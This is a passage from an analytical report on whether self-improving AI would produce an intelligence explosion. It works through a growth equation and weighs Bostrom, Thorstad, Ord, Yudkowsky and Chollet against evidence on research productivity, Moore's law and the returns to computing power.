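The table shows how long the system would take to become a thousand times as intelligent. Only the timing in the top row appears in Bostrom or Thorstad; the other figures were calculated from the equation for this report. For comparison, the last column leaves out the system's own effort, so the team does all the work.

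| β | r | First doubling | Doubling from 500 to 1,000 | Thousandfold gain | Thousandfold gain by the team alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 7.5 months | 19 hours | 18 months | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.8 months | 3 weeks | 39 months | 130 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 months | 18 months | 13 years | 2,200 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12.7 months | 40 years | 129 years | 46,000 years |

In every row, intelligence starts out growing at 2k, or about 7.7 percent a month, because I^(1−β) equals 1 at I = 1 whatever β is. β affects only how difficulty changes from then on. The times to the first doubling therefore differ by only about five months, while the times to a thousandfold gain differ by a factor of more than eighty. We couldn't tell which row we were in from today's rate of improvement alone.

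At β = 0.5, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last, and a constant team would take over a century to achieve the thousandfold gain. With the system's help it takes a little over three years, and the doublings still get shorter. At β = 1, the doublings lengthen at first, because the team's contribution matters less as the system grows, and then settle at 18 months. At β = 1.5, they keep lengthening. The system's help still cuts the time for the thousandfold gain from 46,000 years to 129, but that is too slow to call an explosion.

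### Where the threshold lies

The change of behaviour at β = 1 is one case of a more general rule, which follows from the standard equation, dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β), if research effort R rises in proportion to the technology level A.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why that might happen. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Effort therefore doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and R = cA for some constant c. Then:

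1. Substituting cA for R gives dA/dt = c^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
2. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c^λ × A^(λ−β).
3. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls.

Since r = λ/β, growth accelerates when r is above 1, is exponential when r equals 1, and fades when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

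Each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort that the AI researchers supply. At r = 2, keeping the growth rate steady takes only about 1.4 times as much effort after each doubling, so growth speeds up. At r = 0.5, it takes four times as much, so growth slows down. If λ = 1 and r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third 6, and the whole infinite series takes 41 months, which is how a smooth equation can reach infinity in a finite time.

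Diminishing returns therefore defeat the argument only if they push r below 1. Evidence that research is getting harder shows that β is above 0. To rule out acceleration by this route, a critic must also show that difficulty rises faster than the AI researchers' ability to overcome it. Pointing out that AI would be improving itself isn't enough to establish an explosion either, because that is also true in the bottom row of the table.

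Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom looks stronger in this light. He objects both that research effort grew and that chip capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. When a technology improves steadily, r is above 1 if the technology improves faster than the effort behind it grows. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so on this rough reckoning Thorstad's criticism holds only if machine intelligence rose less than eighteenfold over the same period, measured on a scale where twice the intelligence does twice as much research. Computers did almost no research by themselves in those years, so we can't determine from the historical record whether their intelligence rose by more or less than that.

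### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky also treats self-improvement as a matter of thresholds. He asks about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more an AI improves when it uses its abilities to get faster hardware, more hardware, or better algorithms. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons in the reactor set off fissions that released more neutrons. The reaction grew if each neutron led on average to more than one new neutron, and died away if it led to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was only 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

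For self-improving AI, Yudkowsky describes a case on each side of the threshold and one close to it:

- Returns might be far below the threshold. Suppose that w units of work bring a return equal to the logarithm of w. In base 10, a thousand units bring back 3. Reinvesting those 3 brings the return to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
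- Returns might be slightly above it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its discoveries, and AI might join in as one more contributor among billions. Growth would speed up gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- Returns might be far above it. An AI might quickly rewrite its software or get hold of much more hardware, and use its new abilities to find further improvements.

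Yudkowsky defends the last of these by pointing out that people have used the gains from farming, science and computing to produce more of the same, but never to build better brains. An AI could improve its own equivalent of a brain, so he infers that its growth should be much steeper than ours. This is a good reason to expect an extra feedback loop, but it doesn't show how strong the loop would be. He says we know too little about the possible algorithms for precise calculation.

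The standard equation leaves out how soon each return arrives, which greatly affects the speed of growth. In Fermi's reactor, a small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the undelayed neutrons alone had had a ratio of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by editing its code would, for the same return, improve faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

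### What the result depends on

Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which he calls the *generation time*. He proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The standard equation implicitly assumes that it does, because it treats every tiny improvement as immediately available for making the next.

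Suppose the system in Bostrom's example could put its improvements to use only once every six months, with the same returns otherwise. After 18 months, when the original version's intelligence becomes infinite, this one would be about four times as intelligent as at the start. It would pass a thousand times its starting intelligence in the seventh round, after three and a half years, and its percentage gain would keep rising each round. A minimum generation time therefore keeps the forecast finite and delays the explosion, but it need not prevent a dramatic acceleration. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, much more likely than the infinite kind.

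The threshold at r = 1 also depends on research effort rising in proportion to the technology. Efficiency gains can raise effort this way because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, but other improvements might not. Cunningham and colleagues handle the general case by multiplying the elasticities around the feedback loop (the percentage change in each output caused by a one percent change in its input). If a 10 percent better technology brings only 5 percent more effective research effort, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. This could happen if human judgement, data or computing power for experiments became a bottleneck.

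The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Both descriptions are valid, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the system can do, which neither a chess rating nor a general intelligence score measures directly.

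Another assumption is that λ and β stay constant. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which human population would become infinite by 2026 if its accelerating growth continued. Growth had in fact been accelerating, but population is now on course to level off at around 11 billion. An AI might likewise pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it, although Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

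Conversely, an early fall in the growth rate doesn't rule out a later explosion. With β = 0.8, which puts r at 1.25, growth in the modified example falls from 7.7 percent a month to about 6.4 percent while intelligence quadruples. Growth then speeds up, but it doesn't regain its original rate until the system is about 27 times as intelligent as when it started. The initial slowdown occurs because the team's fixed contribution loses importance faster than the system's contribution gains it.

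Finally, the equation leaves out the limits that real growth must eventually reach. Chalmers accepts that finite energy rules out infinite intelligence, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes in it. They use the equation to describe growth over a limited stretch. Ord lists several things that might end it, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the best performance that any neural network could achieve, and a shortage of data on subjects that people have never written down. Some of these could stop an explosion well short of the best possible mind. But a ceiling weakens the case for a takeoff only if it is close to human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit.

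### Why the curve is steep but unbroken

After 15.5 months, the system in Bostrom's example is ten times as intelligent as it was at the start. It reaches a hundred times its starting level about two months later, and a thousand times about a week after that. On a graph covering fifty years, the line would look vertical. But the system's rate of improvement depends on the level it has already reached, and is finite whenever that level is finite. The system therefore takes time to go from ten to a hundred times its starting level, and it passes through every level in between.

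The approach is gradual too, if the system has been contributing in proportion to its intelligence all along. It would be raising the growth rate 14 percent above what the team could achieve alone three years before the clock starts, 33 percent eighteen months before, and 100 percent at the start. People measuring AI's contribution to research would have some warning, but much less time to act on it than the slow early climb might suggest.

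The equation produces a jump only if we add something to it. AI might contribute almost nothing to research until it acquires some last missing skill, and then contribute as much as the whole human team. In the example, this would double the growth rate overnight, though the level of intelligence would still rise continuously. The discovery of a much better design would make the level itself jump. Neither follows from AI improving itself, so each needs its own evidence.

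Long generation times can make a steep curve look like a jump. When the system applies its improvements only every six months, the seventh round takes it from about 220 times its original intelligence to more than 11,000 times in a single step. Somebody who saw only those last two versions would call that a discontinuity. But the multiple gained in each round had already grown from 1.5 to nearly 8, so anyone who had measured the earlier rounds could have predicted that the next multiple would be much larger.

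## The objection that discoveries get harder to make

Self-improvement accelerates only if AI adds to research effort faster than discoveries get harder. Sceptics expect the difficulty to grow faster, because research in almost every field has needed more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress. Thorstad gives the fullest version of this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and takes much of his evidence from Bloom and colleagues.

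### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad rejects the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI could come close to human intelligence, and doubts only the growth others expect after that. Such growth would have to be extremely fast. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years.

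He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior probability. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence, and can't just show that such growth is physically possible. That seems fair, but how improbable the claim looks depends on what we compare it with. A prediction in 1972 that the best chips would have 33 million times as many transistors within fifty years would also have been extraordinary, and it would have been right. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, and sees nothing extraordinary in expecting it to keep accelerating. But Thorstad gives the example of world population, whose growth also accelerated and then stopped accelerating, and this is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the economic pattern.

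His next argument is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for each billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) spent on drug research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

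Thorstad grants that this may not matter much to a research programme aiming only slightly beyond what we already know. But reaching superintelligence would take many rounds of improvement, and even a small loss of research productivity in each round would compound into a large one. Suppose that every round makes an AI 10 percent better and lowers research productivity by 2 percent. After 73 rounds, the AI is about a thousand times better, and research productivity has fallen to less than a quarter of its original level. If research effort had stayed fixed, the next round would take more than four times as long as the first.

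But effort would not stay fixed if the AI were doing the research. If its effort rises in proportion to its ability, it supplies about a thousand times as much after 73 rounds. That far outweighs the fourfold loss of productivity, so improvement is more than 200 times as fast as at the start. If each round instead lowers productivity by 15 percent, improvement slows to less than 1 percent of its original pace. Because effort compounds too, improvement slows only if productivity falls by more than about 9 percent per round.

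The same commenter on *Summary* says Thorstad overlooks this in a blog post, where he writes that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. The commenter adds that Thorstad avoids the mistake in the paper itself. In a footnote, Thorstad says his claim is about what a fixed amount of research effort yields and is compatible with AI researchers having better memories or learning faster than people.

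Research productivity might not fall for AI researchers as it has for human ones. Thorstad replies that the exhaustion of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher, human or artificial, will tend to make the easy discoveries first and be left with harder ones. This is convincing about the long run, but it doesn't establish how soon AI researchers would run short, because a discovery that is hard for people might be easy for a machine that can check a million possibilities. AI could begin with a stock of unmade discoveries that are easy for it, and exhaust them later.

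In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests a further reason for a slowdown. Even if AI systems keep improving, perhaps exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder still. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and mentions theoretical physics as a field that some people think has already run into one. In the standard equation, a complexity brake would show up as a large β. Neither Walsh's argument nor Thorstad's principle about problems and agents determines how large β is, so we need to measure it.

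### What Bloom and colleagues found

The best-known measurements come from a study by Bloom and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment. The method also makes some allowance for declining talent, since less able researchers are usually paid less. They measure output as the percentage growth of something they can count, such as the transistors on a chip.

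Bloom and colleagues calculated the eighteenfold rise in effort behind Moore's law by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Counting only research that seems closely related to chip density lowers the factor to 8, and a broader count raises it to 26.

Crop yields in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Over the forty years to 2009, research on better corn seed grew 23-fold, while a broader count that includes research on pests, weeds and disease grew about fivefold. Effort grew at least as much for soybeans and less for wheat. Research productivity fell for all three crops, but cotton's rose slightly on the broader count.

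Pharmaceutical research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while its productivity, measured by new drug approvals, fell by a factor of five. For cancer, the ratio of years of life saved per 100,000 people to published clinical trials fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that discoveries in a field can get easier for a while before they get harder.

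"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity has fallen across the entire American economy. This answers the possible objection that research as a whole never slows, because people keep inventing new technologies as old ones run out of improvements. The paper measures growth in *total factor productivity*, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The economy must now double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

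The table gives the estimates of β in the 2017 version of the study. The last column is 1/β, which equals the returns to research, r, if extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
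| Soybeans | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Corn | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The study gives no β for medicine, because the result would depend on the units in which we measure health.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the smallest β. This is because β measures how much harder research gets for a given amount of improvement, and chips improved enormously. A 10 percent improvement in chip density lowered research productivity by about 2 percent, as in the milder version of the example above. In the whole economy, a 10 percent improvement lowered it by about 28 percent, far past the point at which self-improvement would slow down. Bloom and colleagues think research effort on chips grew so quickly because better chips are useful almost everywhere,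 which made it worth paying for research even as each researcher achieved less.

### Fewer easy discoveries, or more to learn?

Research productivity can fall even while easy discoveries remain. Benjamin Jones attributes the fall to the growing amount that each generation has to learn, which he calls the *burden of knowledge*. Besides the eight-year rise in the age at which great scientists and inventors became active, he found that the age of peak achievement rose from around 30 in 1900 to nearly 40 in 2000, a result that *Scientific stagnation* quotes. People did not make up for the late start by achieving more after middle age.

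Jones used the two world wars to check whether long training was necessary. Scientists who lost years of training to a war seem to have made up those years afterwards, which they wouldn't have needed to do if long training were only a custom. Physics provides another check. While physicists were developing quantum mechanics in the early twentieth century, they cited mostly recent work, and they finished their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages. The new theory had apparently made much of the older knowledge unnecessary.

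The burden also makes researchers specialise. Inventors have become less likely to switch fields between patents, and patent teams have been growing by more than 10 percent a decade. AI might avoid much of this too, since a developer can train one system in many fields. Thorstad concedes that maintaining large stocks of knowledge is a problem "at which artificial agents excel", but thinks this answers only a small part of the objection, because easy discoveries would still be scarce.

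We can roughly estimate the effect of longer training alone. Someone who becomes active at 23 and stops making discoveries at 60 has 37 productive years. Starting at 31 leaves 29, a loss of just over a fifth. The loss may be more serious if people have their boldest ideas when young, but it is tiny compared with a 41-fold fall in research productivity. For the burden of knowledge to explain most of the decline, narrow specialisation and the difficulty of working in large teams would have to reduce productivity far more than the lost years do. Nobody seems to have measured those effects well enough to say how much of them AI could undo.

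### The dispute over the data

Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress reviewed this debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* and found considerable agreement on the facts. In almost every field that economists have studied, steady percentage growth has required increasing research effort, and companies in China and Germany show the same pattern as American ones. Other indicators are consistent with this pattern. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to work from the preceding twenty years, but the share is now closer to half.

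Bloom and colleagues and their critics disagree about what this means. In a simplified example, Clancy considers American corn between 1980 and 2008, when agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find, because yield growth slowed from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent. Their critics would disagree, because the same research effort kept adding the same number of bushels each year.

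This choice of words doesn't affect the argument about takeoff, since equal steps from equal effort mean that β is 1. A more serious problem is that β for corn is 4.5 or more in the table. Those estimates cover a longer period and count only research aimed at corn yields, not all agricultural research, and this narrower research effort grew several times over. Self-improvement would be right on the threshold if β were 1, but would fade quickly if it were 4.5. Corn yields are easy to measure, yet the estimate still depends this much on which research is counted, so estimates for technologies that are harder to measure deserve even more caution.

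Another objection, from Alexey Guzey and Eric Rischel, is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. For example, people invented the car instead of breeding faster horses. Clancy points out that the figures for medicine and for the whole economy should already reflect new inventions, and research productivity fell there too. But the figures for the whole economy use total factor productivity, which is a poor measure of invention. Its growth in the United States has slowed since 2000 partly because people spend more on services and move house less often. The measure of research effort is also very broad, including money spent on making music, books and films.

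An article in the magazine Asterisk (2025) goes further and argues that ideas are not getting harder to find. In its example, researchers keep developing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so crop yields stagnate even though the research is going well. The main evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked a census of American firms to their patents. The average firm now gets about 50 percent more patents for each dollar of research than in 1977. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the steep fall we would expect if ideas had become much harder to find.

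Newer patents might be more trivial than older ones. To check, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and frozen food score highly on this measure. Firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Asterisk attributes slower growth to markets, where less productive firms have been gaining ground on more productive ones.

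This is good evidence that the economic slowdown isn't purely due to a shortage of inventions. But research productivity, in the sense that matters for the standard equation, could still have fallen, because a firm could produce the same number of patents every year while each one improved its products by a smaller percentage. Investors also value the average new patent less than they used to, which might reflect badly functioning markets, as the article argues, but might equally mean that the inventions are worth less. Unsold inventions also can't explain the chip figures, because manufacturers sold the denser chips and still needed 18 times the effort for each doubling.

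If Asterisk is right that markets caused the slowdown, sceptics lose some of their best evidence. An AI company that improves its own research software can start using it the same day, without having to win customers from an established rival, so the slowdown would be weak evidence about how fast AI could improve itself.

### What Moore's law implies

Thorstad cites Moore's law as a prime example of declining research productivity, but someone who expects an explosion can use the same figures against him:

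1. Effort rose 18-fold in 43 years. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.89, and dividing by 43 gives growth of about 6.7 percent a year.
2. Density doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year.
3. For a steadily improving technology, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. So r is 35/6.7, or about 5.

We don't need to know λ for this calculation, because the historical record already reflects any duplication of effort. Other ways of counting effort give an eightfold rise, which would make r about 7, or a 26-fold rise, which would make it about 4.6. All of these values are well above 1, the threshold at which self-improvement starts to accelerate if research effort grows in proportion to the technology. Chips therefore got 18 times harder to improve and still had returns high enough for an explosion.

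But no explosion followed, because chips weren't doing the research. Denser chips may have helped the engineers who designed the next generation, but doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. With r at about 5, growth would have sustained itself if each doubling of density had raised total research effort by at least 14 percent. That increase would be easy to reach with AI researchers that run on the chips, but hard with human engineers who use them as tools. How much research a better chip makes possible depends on how well AI turns computing power into useful work, which transistor counts don't measure.

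The figure of 5 may also be too high. If discoveries in materials science helped chipmakers, the total leaves out some of the effort behind the progress. Bloom and colleagues note that such outside help would make research look more productive, so it can't explain the decline they found. But it is a problem for the argument about takeoff, because an AI that did only the chipmakers' share of the research would not reproduce what other fields contributed.

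High returns in the past don't guarantee high returns in the future either, because a field can have an r of 5 for forty years and then approach a physical limit. When Thorstad was writing, the best chips had transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and most forecasters thought that Moore's law would end within the decade or had already ended.

Applying the economy's r of 0.3 to AI would be just as arbitrary. That figure is an average over everything from farming to haircuts, and the units are different, since doubling total factor productivity is a far greater achievement than doubling transistor density. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, also doesn't think that falling research productivity rules out faster growth. In a later review of growth theory, he writes that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas.

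Moore's law shows that a steep fall in research productivity is not enough to prevent an explosion. To find out whether AI capability would explode, we would have to estimate r for AI research itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that good estimates for the most advanced AI are hard to obtain.

### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson wrote the most direct reply to Thorstad. Kirk-Giannini presents it in a 2025 post, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They model mathematically when growth would accelerate and argue that the evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. By default, they assume that research effort rises in proportion to computing power, adjusted for better software.

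One commenter objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because a new colleague brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. If the company could copy her, the copies would start with identical knowledge, but they could retrain and develop their own ideas. If it hired more people instead, it would have to accept less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both may be right at different scales. Ten Avas working on ten separate problems would lose little by being alike, but ten thousand working on the same few problems might mostly repeat each other's mistakes.

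Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues similarly that, although critics are right that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

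This seems the best reply to Thorstad, because his objections concern growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. In the discussion of *Summary*, a defender of his paper justifies this requirement by saying that a brief acceleration would resemble the growth of world population since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in human history. Another participant replies that the break would come when humans were no longer the most intelligent agents and had lost control of their future, and that an intelligence explosion lasting a few days might be enough to cause this.

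In a shorter explosion, small losses of productivity have less time to accumulate, but that doesn't help if the loss is large from the start. Suppose that AI's research effort doubles whenever the technology does. If AI research had the same β as chip density, the first doubling would lower research productivity by about 13 percent, and progress would speed up by about 74 percent. With the β of the whole economy, the first doubling would cut research productivity to less than a tenth, and progress would slow to less than a fifth of its original pace. In that case, even the weak version would need a rapid increase in chips or other outside inputs to keep AI improving quickly.

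## The objection that more intelligence buys less and less

Self-improvement could peter out even if AI research never got harder, because each improvement might be worth less than the one before. People who expect this often combine two objections that need different evidence. The first is that intelligence rises slowly with computing power, so an AI with a thousand times as many chips would be only somewhat smarter. The second is that added intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains in research and in the world, however cheaply a developer can obtain it.

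### What more computing power bought

Thorstad supports the objection about computing power with figures from Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Within each of the five fields the paper covers, performance rose by roughly the same amount every time computing power rose tenfold.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation that computing power explains |
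|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | One third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Similarity of the predicted shape to the real one, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

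Steady progress therefore required exponential growth in computing power. Chess programs used about a hundred million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957. Looking further ahead multiplies the number of positions a program must consider. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Similarly, doubling a weather model's detail in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

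Some of these estimates are less reliable than others. The one for protein folding rests on five systems, because very few research teams published how much computing power they used. The one for oil comes from a single company, BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were too sparse or erratic. It also adjusts for BP running out of easy places to drill, which lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points a year for any given amount of computing power.

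Software improved over the same decades, so some of the gains that correlate with computing power may have come from better programs. Thompson and colleagues mention that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more computing power.

Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He draws the same conclusion from a comparison with transistor counts, which rose 33 million times in fifty years. If exponential growth in computing power brings only linear growth in intelligence, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. He invites anyone who dislikes these measures to suggest others that show consistent exponential improvement, and says nobody has offered a plausible one.

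### What the scale measures

Ord measures progress in chess by the odds of winning instead of by ratings. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program with ten times the computing power of its rival has a 242-point lead, which makes it about a 4-to-1 favourite. With a hundred times the computing power, it is about a 16-to-1 favourite. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, so their odds against an opponent of fixed strength grew by about 24 percent a year, doubling roughly every three years.

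Thorstad is still right that performance lagged behind computing power, because the odds rose only fourfold for every tenfold increase in computing power. But the lag is much less serious on this scale, because exponential growth in computing power was enough to produce exponential growth in the odds, though at a lower rate.

The measures for weather, protein folding and oil can't show sustained exponential growth, because they have limits. A forecast can't have an error below zero, and a company can't succeed at more than 100 percent of its wells. Near such a limit, counting failures may be more informative. A driller who goes from 90 to 99 percent success has raised the success rate by only a tenth, but has cut the share of dry wells by a factor of ten.

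Changing the scale doesn't always remove the diminishing returns, though. Returns still diminish steeply if we measure weather forecasting by how many days of warning it gives. Two extra days may be worth a lot to a farmer, but by the trends Thompson and colleagues fitted to the data, a five-day forecast needs about 700 times as much computing power as a three-day forecast of the same accuracy.

Some writers doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked from less to more intelligent, and notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer behind The Technium, calls this assumption the most common misconception about intelligence. If there is no single scale, both the claim that intelligence will explode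 and Thorstad's claim that it rises slowly with computing power are poorly defined.

To forecast takeoff, we can avoid much of this dispute by asking how much more research an AI does when it gets better. Suppose that research output behaved like the odds in chess, so that software ten times as efficient made an AI four times as productive. Self-improvement would then accelerate only if the returns to research, r, were above about 1.7 rather than 1. A technology with the returns of computer chips would still be well above that threshold. Suppose instead that every tenfold gain in efficiency added the same fixed amount of research. Progress would then eventually slow down at any positive β, and the objection would be right.

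An AI developer can also use extra computing power to run more copies of the same AI. Slow growth in intelligence therefore limits research only to the extent that more copies are a poor substitute for a smarter AI, because they repeat each other's work or the problem is too hard for any of them.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, challenged the value of intelligence itself in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

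Chollet starts by denying that there is any such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human. Yudkowsky replies that most of the problems covered by the theorem have no pattern to find, and that the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

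- Someone who always gives heads a 73 percent chance does well with one particular coin and badly with most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. It soon does well with any coin that has a steady bias.
- A person can also spot a coin that alternates between heads and tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as fair.

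Each method is more general than the last, and none of them does much worse than guessing if the coin is fair. This seems to fully answer the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't show how much more general an AI could be than a person.

Chollet next argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever person raised in the jungle, he writes, "is but a hairless ape", and a human brain put into an octopus might not survive for more than a few days. He concludes that nobody can make a mind much more intelligent just by improving the brain. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but points out that it might not need much. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games to study, and within three days it had taught itself to play Go far better than any person. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a program can play millions of games against itself and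 every game has a clear result. A scientist studying a slow disease can't get results as quickly or as clearly.

Chollet also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its great problems. Yudkowsky answers that humans are too alike for this to be much evidence about other minds. The best human Go players, for example, would have been a bad guide to what AlphaGo Zero could do. This argument removes Chollet's evidence for a limit, but it doesn't provide evidence that returns stay high beyond the human range.

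Chollet and Yudkowsky come closest to a measurable disagreement over AI research itself. Chollet writes that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, since most of our ability lies in shared tools and knowledge. Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up by a factor of perhaps 50 if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to use ordinary computers. If only their processors were a thousand times faster, he would expect a factor of five at most.

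These are guesses, but in making them Yudkowsky concedes steeply diminishing returns. If a thousandfold gain in thinking speed makes research only 50 times as fast, and smaller gains follow the same pattern, r would need to be above about 1.8 for self-improvement to accelerate. That is close to the figure we get from chess. Someone can therefore reject Chollet's claim that brains hardly matter and still think that much of each improvement is wasted.

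### Linear science from exponential effort

Chollet's main empirical argument is that science already improves itself and hasn't exploded. Scientists invent computers and the internet, which help them do more science, yet he thinks their progress is roughly linear. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he cites work by Michael Nielsen in which panels of experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. The total rating for each period stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine, while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

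He blames what he calls "exponential friction". As a field grows, its researchers spend more time communicating, newcomers have more to learn, and the remaining experiments are more expensive. He compares science to a falling device that uses its own acceleration to accelerate harder, but still reaches a top speed because air resistance grows too. He expects a self-improving AI to behave the same way, but calls this an intuition, not a proof.

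In his essay, Chollet makes the stronger claim that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world economic output on almost any timescale proves this false, and he is right about the literal claim. But the numbers of workers and machines in the economy have also grown, and growth of a few percent a year is much slower than an explosion.

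Yudkowsky mostly agrees with Chollet about science. In his reply, he accepts that recent progress has been roughly linear and, as elsewhere, blames human bureaucracies. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives people great influence, but thinks that science has been accelerating because scientists keep using its results to make better tools. Expert ratings of discoveries can't easily settle whether science has been accelerating, because they don't measure how much each discovery helped later research.

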